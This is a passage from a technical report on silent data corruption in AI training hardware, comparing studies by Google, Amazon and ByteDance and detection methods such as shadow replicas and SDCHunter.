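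Corruption was therefore probably more frequent in the Gemini 2.5 run than in the first one, or Google noticed more of it. A larger cluster could explain some of the difference. The two figures also measure different things, because a defective chip can corrupt several steps in the few minutes before the system removes it, and engineers might count those steps as one event.

Silent corruption was only a small part of the hardware problems. Failures of all kinds interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour. Most delayed training by only tens of seconds, because the system continued with fewer chips until the failed ones recovered.

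### Why the true numbers are probably higher

Meta counted errors that stopped the run, and Google counted errors that made a step look suspicious. Errors that did neither are missing from both counts. These could include corrupted gradients that look normal, which Meta has since described, and the weight drift that Ma and colleagues found.

If the same chips repeat the step, Google's replay will also miss a defect that gives the same wrong answer both times. Such a case would count among the 94% of alarms classed as false.

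Engineers can also mistake a silent error for something else, such as the software bug that ByteDance's developers looked for. Meta attributed 54 interruptions to software bugs and listed seven timeouts with an unknown cause, and a few of these may have been caused by silent errors. Some of the six cases that Meta attributed to SDC may also have had another cause, because Meta gives SDC as an example of a suspected hardware problem rather than a confirmed one. With only six cases, one or two wrong attributions would change the rate noticeably.

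A rough calculation suggests that the six errors Meta reported are on the low side. If one GPU in a thousand were defective, and each defective GPU made an error every 1,100 hours, Meta's cluster would have produced about 19 errors in 54 days. But the first rate comes mainly from CPUs and the second from another company's accelerators, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

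*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks for silent errors built into the hardware of Ironwood, Google's newest training chip. Earlier generations relied on software to find these errors. Ironwood's matrix unit has a self-test that runs at the factory, before deployment and during operation. Its vector unit, which handles operations such as softmax, reruns randomly chosen instructions from live work whenever part of the unit would otherwise be idle, so the check doesn't slow the chip down.

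The vector unit consists of many parallel lanes, and the second check repeats the work of odd-numbered lanes on even-numbered ones. Because different circuits do the calculation the second time, the check detects even a lane that always makes the same mistake. Across Google's fleet, it has consistently found defective chips that every other screening method had missed. At least some of Google's earlier counts must have left out such chips.

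Other developers have run into the same difficulty. In January 2024, *Computing's Hidden Menace* (Parthasarathy, 2024) announced that the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, was working on SDC. Specialists from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies later wrote a white paper on SDC in AI for the group. It is summarised in Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability*, an article promoting one vendor's chip monitors. According to the paper, silent errors are most likely when several causes coincide, such as a dip in voltage on a hot chip under heavy load. AI accelerators are especially exposed because they often run close to their power and temperature limits. The paper compares finding SDC to looking for a needle in a haystack, and devotes a section to open research questions.

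A developer can estimate the SDC rate by repeating a random sample of all computations, whether or not they look suspicious, just as pollsters estimate the views of people they didn't ask. The repeat has to run on different circuits, and the sample has to be large enough to include rare errors. Computer Architecture Today is therefore too pessimistic in calling measurement of the SDC rate a contradiction in terms on the grounds that nobody can measure silence. Ironwood's second check does sample at random, but it covers only the vector unit, and Jouppi and colleagues give no error rate from it. For GPUs, the largest public body of evidence from live training comes from ByteDance, where Lei and colleagues ran checks over 35 million GPU-hours.

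## Fifteen faulty Amazon machines compared with healthy ones

Ma and colleagues trained the same models on machines with real defects and on healthy machines, then compared the results number by number. Theirs was the first detailed study of language-model training on hardware known to be defective. It was done on a smaller scale than the training of Gemini or Llama 3. Google and Meta could count silent errors in those larger runs, but they couldn't measure the errors' effect on the models because neither company trained a second, fault-free copy for comparison.

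### How the comparison worked

Three of the four authors work at Amazon Web Services, and the machines came from a cloud provider's fleet. Each machine, or node, contains several accelerators. The provider tests each node when installing it and again when a customer returns it. The tests put heavy load on the links between chips and on the arithmetic units, and run a short training job whose correct results are already known. Fifteen nodes had failed because of SDC. Some were healthy at first and began to fail only after use in training.

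The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one that ran the same job at the same time. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, so all healthy nodes produced identical bits. Any difference on a faulty node therefore had to come from silent data corruption.

A difference between the nodes doesn't show where the damage began, because one wrong number changes everything the chip later computes from it. To isolate the damage, the researchers regularly overwrote each faulty node's values with the healthy node's. They did this at two levels, then let the faulty nodes run without correction.

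| Level | What the healthy node's values replaced | Model | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a layer | The output of every attention and feed-forward block | 16 layers | 4,500 steps |
| One training step | All the weights, after each step | 32 layers | 2,500 steps |
| Whole run | Nothing | 32 layers | 2,500 steps |

The model had 32 layers and was about the size of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. The healthy node made all the comparisons, so a faulty chip couldn't corrupt them.

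### Wrong values inside a layer

The share of wrong values ranged from zero to 2.9%. Node 11 had the highest share, in the attention outputs of the forward pass, and Node 10 came next with 0.48%. On every other node, fewer than two values in 10,000 were wrong. Nodes 2, 3 and 12 made no errors in this experiment, although all three had failed the provider's tests.

Node 15 was at the low end, with about one wrong value in 135 trillion, and only in the backward pass of the feed-forward blocks. Its error rates for individual layers are all whole-number multiples of the smallest one, which suggests that it produced only five wrong numbers in the whole run.

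The researchers also measured how far the wrong values were from the correct ones. For each node, they reported the worst average error in any layer at any point in the run. On Node 15, it was about 2% of the correct value. On Node 10, it reached 1,120 times the correct value in the forward pass. On Node 9, it reached 9.6 trillion times the correct value in the backward pass, according to the paper's table, though in the discussion the researchers wrote only that errors on that node exceeded 100 times the correct value.

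A chip can produce such a ratio without returning an enormous number. If the correct gradient is 10^−13 and the chip returns 1, the error is 10 trillion times the correct value. Gradients are often close to zero, so relative errors in the backward pass can make the corruption look worse than it is.

How often a node made errors was a poor predictor of how large they were. Node 9 produced wrong attention outputs in the forward pass about 2,600 times less often than Node 11, yet had by far the largest relative errors. On all nine nodes with errors in the forward pass, attention outputs were wrong more often than feed-forward outputs, but the paper does not explain why.

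The errors also came in bursts. Nodes 7 and 14 ran correctly for long periods and then produced many wrong values at once. On Nodes 10 and 11, errors were most frequent in the first few steps, probably because starting a run puts more load on the system. That would fit Alibaba's finding that heat and heavy use made CPU errors more frequent.

### Errors in the gradient

For the second experiment, the researchers measured the error in the gradient at each step:

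gradient error = ‖faulty gradient − correct gradient‖ / ‖correct gradient‖

The double bars stand for the norm. The largest error in the experiment was 5.1%, on Node 11. Nodes 1 and 14 reached 3.7%, and the rest stayed below 2%. A 5.1% error at right angles to the correct gradient would rotate the gradient by about three degrees.

This measure can hide some harmful errors because the norm depends mostly on the largest elements. AdamW scales each weight's step separately, so an error that is tiny compared with the whole gradient can still be huge for a weight whose gradient is normally close to zero.

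All 15 nodes produced gradient errors at some point, including the three that had produced none in the first experiment. Node 14 had rarely produced errors before, but now its gradient differed from the correct one at every step. The researchers think the first experiment suppressed errors because constantly exchanging and overwriting values left the accelerators idle more often, and a less heavily loaded chip produces fewer errors.

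That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. The second used twice as many layers and 16 times as many text sequences per step, which gave each step about 32 times as many chances for an error. The first also compared only the blocks' outputs and the gradients they passed back, so it would have missed errors in calculating the gradients of the weights.

### Same loss, different weights

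When the faulty nodes trained without correction, their loss curves were indistinguishable from the healthy node's, but their weights moved steadily away from the healthy node's weights. Node 13 matched its healthy partner exactly for the first 450 steps, then began to drift quickly after its first error.

Most nodes drifted at similar rates, even though some had made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only triggers the drift by pushing training onto a slightly different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how quickly this path separates from the error-free one. The loss surface represents the loss as a height for every possible setting of the weights. Where it is steep and sharply curved, a small difference in the weights leads to a noticeably different gradient, and the next training step increases the difference.

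Experiments without faulty hardware support this explanation. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single starting weight of a small image classifier by the smallest amount the computer could represent. Across many runs, the trained models varied about as much as when all the starting weights were randomly chosen anew. They found the same in a small language model. Training on a node that makes a handful of errors could therefore drift about as far as training on one that makes billions.

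The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) very slightly altered the weights in saved checkpoints of a model with 77 million weights, then trained the original and altered copies on the same batches. Within 200 steps of an alteration at step 2,000, the two copies disagreed on 35.7% of their top next-token predictions, while the loss stayed almost the same. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 of 200 answers changed, but both copies scored 56%. The same alteration at step 4,000 changed none of the answers.

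The most sensitive period differed from run to run. The effect was much weaker in a model with 1.5 billion weights, where about 2.3% of top predictions changed on average. Most of Amazon's faulty nodes probably made their first errors early in the run, and so passed through the same sensitive periods. That may be another reason they drifted at similar rates.

Ma and colleagues go further and say that the drifting models were converging to different optima (low points of the loss surface), but their measurements don't establish this. The usual test is to move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and see whether the loss rises on the way, which would show that a ridge separates them. Ma and colleagues measured only the distance between the weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that in fine-tuned language models this distance was little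 or no help in predicting the height of such a ridge. The Amazon models were also still far from any low point after 2,500 steps.

The claim that drift doesn't depend on the number of errors is also less certain than it looks. The error rates come from the first experiment, in which the corrections may have suppressed errors, so the nodes' true rates in the uncorrected runs may have been more similar. A healthy node with one slightly altered starting weight would have been a useful comparison. If it had drifted as fast as the faulty nodes, the later errors could have added little to the drift.

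### Fine-tuning and two ruined models

The researchers then fine-tuned the model Mistral 7B, or trained it further for a particular task, using six sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran all six tasks on each of the 15 faulty nodes, for a total of 90 runs. To put the differences in context, they also fine-tuned the model on a healthy node with the training questions in a different random order.

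In 28 of the 90 runs, the model gave the same answers as the one from the healthy node. In another 60, some answers changed, but accuracy ranged only from 2.8 percentage points below the healthy result to 4.1 points above it. On MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, up to 42% of the answers changed while accuracy remained within three points of 37%. The model often got these questions wrong, so an answer could easily change from one wrong answer to another.

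The paper says the faults changed no more answers than a new random order did, and its full results support this for five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a set of school science questions called ScienceQA, the new order changed 14.6% of the answers, but six of the faulty nodes changed more, including Node 9, which changed 21.5%. The researchers tried only one alternative order, so the higher figures may still be within the normal range.

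The remaining two runs, both on Node 6, failed. During fine-tuning on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the loss spiked near the end, and the finished model got every question wrong. Before fine-tuning, the model had answered 56% correctly. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the damaged model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

The main text discusses only this failure, but the full table in the appendix shows that Node 6 also scored zero on RACE, another reading test. The main text also lists Node 6 among the nodes whose loss spiked midway and then recovered, so either it spiked twice or one of the node numbers is a misprint. Nodes 4 and 7 also had loss spikes on CosmosQA, but theirs came earlier, and both models recovered to 90% accuracy. All the fine-tuning runs used gradient clipping, which didn't prevent the failures.

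The earlier measurements gave no warning that Node 6 would do the most damage.

| Node | Wrong attention outputs, forward pass | Largest gradient error | Tasks with changed answers (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.2% | 0 |
| 3 | None | Almost zero | 5 |
| 6 | 1.7 per billion | 0.4% | 6, two with zero accuracy |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1.0% | 6 |
| 11 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 6 |
| 14 | 0.06 per billion | 3.7% | 4 |

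Node 10 made errors constantly but never caused a loss spike in pretraining or fine-tuning. A company therefore couldn't safely keep a defective machine in service just because its errors were rare or small. It also couldn't rely on a trial run to find a defective machine, since Node 2 completed all six fine-tuning jobs without changing an answer.

The two failures would be easy to notice, because a developer who sees a model score zero will go back to an earlier checkpoint. The other 60 altered models would seem normal. Their errors were untargeted, and most produced a different model of about the same quality. An attacker wouldn't choose bits at random, so these results don't put an upper limit on the harm that the same number of deliberate changes could do.

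### One machine and a short run

In these experiments, the faulty node did all the training computation. Averaging gradients across 1,000 data-parallel groups would shrink a gradient error of 5.1% to roughly 0.005%. This should make loss spikes less likely, but it may not prevent weight drift, since even a very small difference can start the drift.

The pretraining runs were also very short, covering 2,500 steps (about 2.6 billion tokens) of a schedule designed for 100,000 steps. The first 2,000 steps were warm-up, when the learning rate was still rising to its full value. None of these runs had a loss spike, and the researchers suggest that the runs may have been too short, or the model too small, for one to appear.

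All 15 nodes had failed the provider's tests, so the study didn't cover defects that such tests miss. At ByteDance, standard tests missed most of the defective GPUs. The researchers also had no physical access to the machines, and couldn't tell which component was at fault or how hot it was.

No one can repeat the experiments on the same hardware, because the provider was repairing the nodes and returning them to service. Tyagi and colleagues give this dependence on damaged hardware as a reason to simulate faults instead, as they did in 7,664 training runs. Xia and colleagues add that researchers can't control where or when an error occurs on real faulty machines. Simulation solves both problems, but its results may not apply to real machines if the simulated faults are unrealistic.

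### Less stable training and larger models

Three of the same researchers ran a follow-up on 12 faulty nodes to find out what makes training more vulnerable. They pretrained smaller models, mostly for 5,000 steps, with different learning rates, which set the size of each step. They also varied how much weight the optimizer gives to the newest gradient in v, its running average of squared gradients. A high learning rate or a slowly changing v makes training less stable even on healthy hardware.

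They counted a node as clearly worse if its final loss was more than 0.5% above the healthy result.

| Learning rate | Weight of newest gradient in v | Worst final loss compared with healthy node | Nodes clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 5% | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.32% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 5% | One run diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 1% | 0.27% higher | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.1% | 3.08% higher | 6 |

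The faults did little harm when training was stable and much more when it wasn't. The highest learning rate gave the lowest loss on healthy hardware, so a company that tunes its settings for the best result may also make its training less stable and more vulnerable to faulty chips.

The researchers then restarted the high-learning-rate run from a healthy checkpoint saved after warm-up. The faulty nodes finished within 0.05% of the healthy loss, so most of the earlier damage must have begun during warm-up. Kwok and colleagues found a similar pattern in small image classifiers, where tiny changes to the weights had the greatest effect at the very start of training. But starting late didn't prevent damage in a second test, which began from a later checkpoint with different settings. Five faulty nodes ended up clearly worse, although the healthy run was stable throughout.

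Two nodes had problems only when they trained wider models. The first made no errors with layers 1,024 values wide, but did make them at a width of 2,048. The smaller model may not have used the defective circuit, or may not have put enough load on the chip. The second node trained the default model, 2,304 values wide, without error. When the researchers widened the layers to 6,144, it produced increasingly large gradient spikes and finally a NaN. Even when they skipped every step that contained a NaN, the run diverged after about 1,500 steps.

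A company that tests its machines with a small model could therefore miss defects that appear only with a large one. The result also supports the researchers' suggestion that the original pretraining runs may have been too small to show loss spikes. But the result comes from a single node, and the other nodes trained the larger models with almost no loss of quality.

Because ordinary clipping can leave one corrupted element dominant, the researchers also tried limiting each element separately. The better version limited each element relative to its own recent size. With a strict limit, no run diverged at the highest learning rate, and the worst faulty node finished 0.83% above the healthy one. But the strict limit raised the loss on healthy hardware by about 0.6%, and no version prevented the NaNs in the largest model.

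Another option is to make training itself less sensitive. Ma and colleagues suggest steering the optimizer away from sharply curved parts of the loss surface. Liu and colleagues tested a related idea, damping the optimizer during sensitive periods. This reduced the disagreement between their original and altered copies to 0.83% of top predictions, but raised the loss by 0.11. In Amazon's follow-up, the worst faulty node in the most stable setting raised the loss by less than 0.005. The comparison is rough because the models were different, but a developer who cares only about average quality should probably tolerate the drift.

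### The proposed shadow replica

Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating computations may be the most reliable way to catch silent errors, partly because a checksum test on matrix multiplications found few or no errors on most of their faulty nodes. They propose adding a spare data-parallel group, called a shadow replica. At each step, the replica recomputes one regular group's gradient from the same inputs. If the two gradients differ, one of the groups has made an error.

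In a run with 1,000 groups, the replica would add only 0.1% to the hardware, but it would check each group just once every 1,000 steps. At Llama 3's rate of about six seconds per step, it would find a machine that makes errors at every step in less than two hours. A machine that makes errors in one step out of 100 would go unnoticed for about a week on average.

The replica can also catch a defect that gives the same wrong answer every time, because it uses different chips from the group it checks. A mismatch alone doesn't show which group is faulty, so engineers would need a third computation. Both groups must also run deterministically.

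Duplicating every computation would remove the long wait but would normally double the work. Xia and colleagues describe a later system, SpareTrain, that reduces this overhead by doing some of the duplicate work while GPUs would otherwise be idle and by using the forward computations that some training software already repeats.

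## ByteDance's 23 defective GPUs and the replay method that finds them

Ma and colleagues measured how Amazon's faulty machines affected a model but couldn't examine the chips. ByteDance's engineers could, because the defective GPUs came from their own clusters. Ten of the 23 GPUs failed an offline test built from real training workloads, and the other 13 were first noticed when they disrupted live training. Zheng and colleagues used what they learned from these GPUs to design SDCHunter, which finds a defective GPU by repeating the training steps in which something went wrong.

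### Two faults that looked like bugs

The job that stopped because two arrays had different sizes was training a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The program counts how many tokens each expert will receive. Separately, it fills in a table of zeros and ones that records which token goes to which expert. Suppose two experts should receive two tokens each. If a fault changes one 0 in the table to 1, one expert has three tokens in the table but only two in the count, and the program fails when it later tries to divide up the data. (The paper's text places ByteDance's error in the count, but its code listing marks the step that fills in the table.)

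*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the same incident. One wrong bit sent a token to the wrong expert, and the mismatch appeared about 30 operations later, in the backward pass. Engineers took 14 days to find the cause by hand. The paper puts the time at about 30 minutes with OpGuard, a ByteDance debugging tool that looks for the first operation whose results differ between two runs.

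Gradient averaging and clipping don't protect against this kind of error, because the wrong bit is in a routing decision, not a gradient. In a similar case, a GPU miscalculated a remainder that should have kept a token's number within the vocabulary. The program then tried to read past the end of a table and crashed.

The other incident was the intermittent loss spike. Engineers started ten runs on the same cluster from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in runs 1 and 2, but runs 3 and 4 were normal. It then spiked in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 at completely different steps. A coding error would normally cause trouble at the same point each time, so the engineers took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that one GPU was defective.

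Spikes occurred in six of ten attempts, so a single repeat would have had a 40% chance of running without one, and the engineers might have concluded that a restart had solved the problem. As at Adept, irregular timing alone doesn't prove that a chip is faulty unless training is deterministic.

Engineers had good reason to suspect software first. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced a month of failures in jobs that used more than 2,000 GPUs. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, the type of crash that a wrong remainder can cause, 41 came from users' code. ByteDance's staff also interrupted jobs 9,582 times in three months to adjust code or data, so there was often a recent change to blame. Even among the 20 difficult failures that Zhou and colleagues diagnosed, only two came from defective hardware.

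NaNs may be an exception, since three of the four in that month came from infrastructure, which includes hardware. But four cases are too few to base a rule on. When the hardware is at fault, engineers who look at software first can spend days or weeks ruling out software explanations.

### When the defects appeared and what triggered them

Most of ByteDance's defective GPUs passed their tests before deployment and failed later.

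| When ByteDance first detected an error | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In tests before deployment | 25% |
| In the first two months | 25% |
| Within six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

Testing before deployment thus caught a smaller share than at Alibaba (90%) but a larger share than on Google's server platform (12%). Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time, which supports the view that the circuits were wearing out. Meta also describes devices that fail a computational check only after months of use, and regards this as a sign of wear.

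The evidence for ageing is incomplete. The dates show when someone noticed an error, so a GPU that had made rare errors since delivery could appear in the table as a late failure. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how many GPUs of each age were in service, so readers can't tell whether a year-old GPU is more likely to start failing than a new one.

The first detected errors occurred in many different operations. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of GPUs:

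| Operation | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 4 |
| Mixture-of-experts computation | 4 |
| Attention | 3 |
| RMS normalization | 2 |
| Linear layer | 2 |
| Scatter (writing values to listed positions) | 2 |
| Averaging | 2 |
| Other combined or in-house operations | 4 |

Only four GPUs first failed in plain matrix multiplication, the operation that stress tests typically repeat. Attention and linear layers also multiply matrices, but with different data and alongside other work.

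The researchers tested those four GPUs in several number formats. One failed only in FP32, the standard 32-bit format, and one only in FP64, the 64-bit version. The other two failed in FP32, FP64, TF32 (a shortened form of FP32) and 8-bit integers. All four gave correct results in bfloat16 and FP16, so they would have passed a test in the usual training format. They could still harm training, because some steps, such as the optimizer's update, are normally kept in 32 bits.

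Zheng and colleagues suggest that circuits for longer formats fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors. That is plausible, but four GPUs are too few to establish it.

Errors also depended on the numbers in the calculation. In another test, the researchers multiplied FP32 matrices on three defective GPUs, using different ranges of values between about −10 and 10. Two of the GPUs made errors in every range, and the third made them only in certain ranges. In FP64, one GPU was wrong every time and took 50 times as long as normal, while another was wrong less than 1% of the time.

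The size of the errors differed just as much. On one GPU, FP32 results were off by less than 0.001, while another GPU's errors are plotted on a scale that goes up to 20,000. Small errors are harder to find because later operations can absorb them before they produce an obvious outlier.

None of the usual monitoring data distinguished these GPUs from healthy ones. The researchers checked ECC counts, clock speeds, temperatures, performance counters, status registers and reports of hardware exceptions. These describe the chip's condition, not whether its results are correct. Normal temperature readings don't rule out heat as a trigger, because a weak circuit may fail at a temperature that healthy chips tolerate. The Alibaba processor that failed only above 59°C was also within its permitted temperature range when it failed.

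Even the workload that had exposed a defect didn't always reproduce it. On some GPUs, every replay gave a wrong result, while on the GPU that failed least often, only about one in 100 million did. At one second each, 100 million replays would take more than three years, so the replayed workload was probably a single operation lasting a fraction of a millisecond.

### ByteRobust's search by groups

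Before SDCHunter, ByteDance searched for defective GPUs with ByteRobust, a system described by Wan and colleagues. ByteRobust handles failures of every kind and tries the simpler remedies first. When the loss or gradient norm jumps to five times its usual value, or a NaN appears, it stops the job and runs diagnostic tests. If the machines pass, it restarts the job. If the job fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the code. If that also fails, it assumes a fault such as SDC and begins a replay. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, 1.23% of failures reached the replay step.

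Restarting alone resolved 22.7% of failures. ByteRobust treats these as temporary problems, such as a brief network interruption. Some may have been caused by intermittent GPU defects that didn't recur right away, in which case the defective GPU stayed in the cluster.

The replay groups the machines in two ways. Each group runs a smaller version of the original job, with fewer layers and fewer copies of the model. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the first round uses six groups of neighbours: 0 to 3, 4 to 7, and so on. The second round groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 6. If the fault appears in the group 12, 13, 14 and 15 and then in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both.

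This method works well for a single machine that fails often. Two defective machines can produce up to four suspects, although Wan and colleagues say an SDC incident typically involves only one defective machine. The bigger problem is that the fault has to recur in both rounds. When Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a defective GPU, only one run went wrong.

ByteRobust took an average of 71 minutes, and up to two hours, to resolve a NaN, compared with 10 seconds for a GPU memory error. In one case of silent data corruption, engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress tests to find the faulty machines.

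### Corrupted checkpoints and the cost of rare faults

A training run may keep saving corrupted checkpoints while engineers search for the cause, or before they know anything is wrong. To recover, they need a checkpoint from before the first error, but the loss doesn't reliably show when that error occurred. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that pass between operations) by 1% or 10%. At first the loss changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. On GPUs that were actually defective, wrong tensors appeared well before the loss changed, so the last checkpoint before a loss spike may already be corrupted.

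Frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost after a crash, but after a silent error engineers still have to find one saved before the error. ByteRobust can save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9%, whereas other systems may save every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. Meta also saves more often when it is looking for a faulty machine.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how the computing required grows as errors become rarer. The rate in their table is the chance that a step produces an error visible in the loss curve. Both amounts of computing are shares of the total needed for a full training run.

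| Error rate | Steps until a visible error | Corrupted checkpoints | Retraining | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | About 10 | At most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
| 1% | About 100 | About 1 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 or more | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 | 10 or more | 1.51% | 290% |

The debugging column assumes that engineers use ByteRobust's kind of replay. If an error is ten times rarer, they have to replay about ten times as many steps to see it once, and they do so on many machines in parallel. At a rate of 0.01%, finding one defective GPU would take almost as much computing as training three models from scratch.

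The retraining column is less convincing. Its first three rows fit a fixed overhead of 0.01% plus 0.001% per step. At that rate, redoing 10,000 steps would take about 10% of the run, but the table gives 1.51%, the same as for 1,000 steps. The researchers call their estimates optimistic and say the real overhead was much higher.

### Making a training run repeatable

Engineers can search for defective GPUs much faster by checking for any difference in the bits instead of waiting for a visible failure. That requires deterministic training, so ByteDance had to remove several sources of variation unrelated to defects.

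Adept's engineers had found that the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result. The network can also change this order, because the communication software may combine gradients along a different route if a network card fails.

The number of GPUs also affects the loss. When Zheng and colleagues moved a job from 64 healthy GPUs to 128, the loss changed more than when they introduced a defective GPU. Comparing a large run with a small copy of it can therefore mislead. The small copy may also leave out the defective machine. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure on 1,024 machines that didn't recur on 512 because the defective machine wasn't among them.

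ByteDance's training software now fixes the starting points of all random number generators, so that a replay makes the same random choices as the original run. It uses versions of each operation that always add numbers in the same order, and turns off the automatic tuning that might select a different version next time. It also fixes the order in which machines exchange data. These settings apply during normal training as well as in replays, because otherwise a replay might not repeat the calculation that went wrong.

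The main objection to deterministic training is that it can be slow. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown for FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention. In the backward pass, many processors on the GPU contribute to the same gradient. In the fast version, each processor adds its share as soon as it finishes. The deterministic version requires them to add their shares one at a time in a fixed order, which reduced throughput by up to 37.9%.

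Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that deterministic training changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. Their figure covers a whole training step, while the 37.9% loss of throughput is the worst case for a single operation. Still, an operation that loses 37.9% of its throughput takes 61% longer, so if it had taken up 10% of the original step, the whole step would take about 6% longer. ByteDance must therefore have used a faster deterministic version of attention, or run workloads in which the backward pass of attention takes very little time.

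The deterministic backward pass can be made faster because most of the delay comes from poor scheduling. Suppose four processors all contribute to four parts of a gradient. If they all start with the first part, three have to wait. If each starts with a different part and then moves on to the next, none has to wait, and the order of additions is still fixed. Schedules that do this made the pass up to 1.28 times as fast.

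### From the whole cluster to one GPU

Once training is repeatable, SDCHunter can compare parts of the cluster with each other. It splits the data-parallel groups into two halves, pairs each group in one half with a group in the other, and gives both groups in a pair the same data. With eight groups, for example, group 1 is paired with group 5, group 2 with group 6, and so on. If all the GPUs are healthy, the two groups in each pair produce identical bits.

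A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the GPUs in each group form a pipeline. Each stage holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. SDCHunter computes a hash of the data at these boundaries, a checksum that almost always changes if any bit of the data changes. If the hashes from groups 3 and 7 match after the first stage but not after the second, one of the two groups made an error in the second stage.

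To find which group is wrong, SDCHunter runs the same data on spare healthy machines and compares all three results. It removes the group that disagrees with the other two, and training resumes from the latest verified checkpoint. The search takes fewer than 100 training steps, and the job is running again within an hour.

The search for the individual GPU continues offline. SDCHunter replays the problematic step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time hashing every intermediate tensor. The first tensor that differs shows which operation went wrong and on which GPU. Engineers then test that GPU with hardware tools and, if it passes, replay the same operations many times until the error recurs. This also takes less than an hour.

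SDCHunter doesn't hash everything from the start because that would be too slow. In Zheng and colleagues' measurements, hashing only the data that GPUs exchange added 4.3% to the running time, hashing after every layer added 37%, and hashing after every operation added 684%.

Monitoring a GPU closely can also hide its fault. When the researchers added extensive monitoring to two defective GPUs, both made fewer errors, probably because the extra work changed the timing of the calculations. NaNs also appeared that hadn't occurred before. The offline stage needs similarly detailed hashing, so it could miss a fault that the first stage had found.

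Zheng and colleagues replay the full model, whereas ByteRobust removes some layers. They argue that a smaller model might not use the operations and values that trigger a rare defect. The follow-up to the Amazon study supports this, since one faulty node made errors only when it trained a wider model.

SDCHunter can't resolve cases where every copy makes the same error, because all the hashes match. Independent defects are very unlikely to cause this, but a design flaw shared by every chip of one type could. Such a flaw would look to engineers just like a software bug, which also gives the same wrong answer everywhere. For these cases, ByteDance falls back on machines it knows to be good and the manufacturer's diagnostic tools.

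### What each method finds

Zheng and colleagues compared how many of ByteDance's confirmed defective GPUs SDCHunter and other methods could detect. They then injected faults by changing tensor values and counted how many each method detected. The paper gives only percentages, but those for the defective GPUs all correspond to whole numbers out of 40.

| Method | Defective GPUs detected | Injected faults detected |
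|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's diagnostic tool (EUD) | 12 of 40 (30%) | Not tested |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 8 of 40 (20%) | Not tested |
| Monitoring the loss or gradient norm | 10 of 40 (25%) | 16–17% |
| SDCHunter | 40 of 40 (100%) | 91% |

PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors, was the best of the offline tests, but it found only 15 of the 40. Meta's Hardware Sentinel, which looks for suspicious software exceptions, found seven. Meta had reported that Hardware Sentinel outperformed testing on Meta's fleet, but ByteDance's defective GPUs seldom left traces in the logs in time to be useful.

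SDCHunter's perfect score doesn't show that it catches every defective GPU, because the total of 40 includes only GPUs that it detected in production and leaves out any that it missed. The 91% for injected faults is a fairer measure, because the researchers knew about every fault in advance. The paper doesn't explain why SDCHunter missed the other 9%, but rounding probably erased some of the injected errors before they reached a pipeline boundary. Injected faults may also be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

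The share of defective GPUs that NVIDIA's tool detects also depends on which GPUs are tested. Wan and colleagues, also at ByteDance, found that it detected 70%, more than twice the share in the later study. One likely reason is that ByteDance runs such tests before starting a job. GPUs that fail them never enter training, so those that go wrong during training are mostly ones the tool can't detect. All 21 defective machines that Zhou and colleagues report had passed the manufacturers' checks.

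In the injection tests, SDCHunter detected a fault after three steps on average and identified the faulty GPU every time. Monitoring the loss took 127 steps, and monitoring the gradient norm took 109. Neither of these methods could identify the GPU, because the error had spread through the cluster by then. SDCHunter slowed the job by less than 4% in tests with models of 50 and 150 billion weights on 128 and 512 GPUs.

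A search of fewer than 100 steps is still too short for the rarest defects. If a GPU makes an error in one step out of 100, a replay of 100 steps has a 63% chance of exposing it. If it makes an error in one step out of 1,000, the chance is about 10%. Hashing improves the odds because it detects errors too small to affect the loss, but the fault still has to recur during the replay. Zheng and colleagues advise companies to save the exact workload that triggered an alarm, so they can keep replaying it after the main job has moved to other machines.

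SDCHunter also needs a visible problem, such as a crash or loss spike, before it starts, so a GPU that produces slightly wrong gradients without causing one may never be tested. Zheng and colleagues hope to reduce the overhead of hashing enough to run it all the time, by computing hashes while data is already moving between GPUs. Another ByteDance team, Lei and colleagues, instead checks selected computations during live training.

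## ByteDance's checks during live training over 35 million GPU-hours

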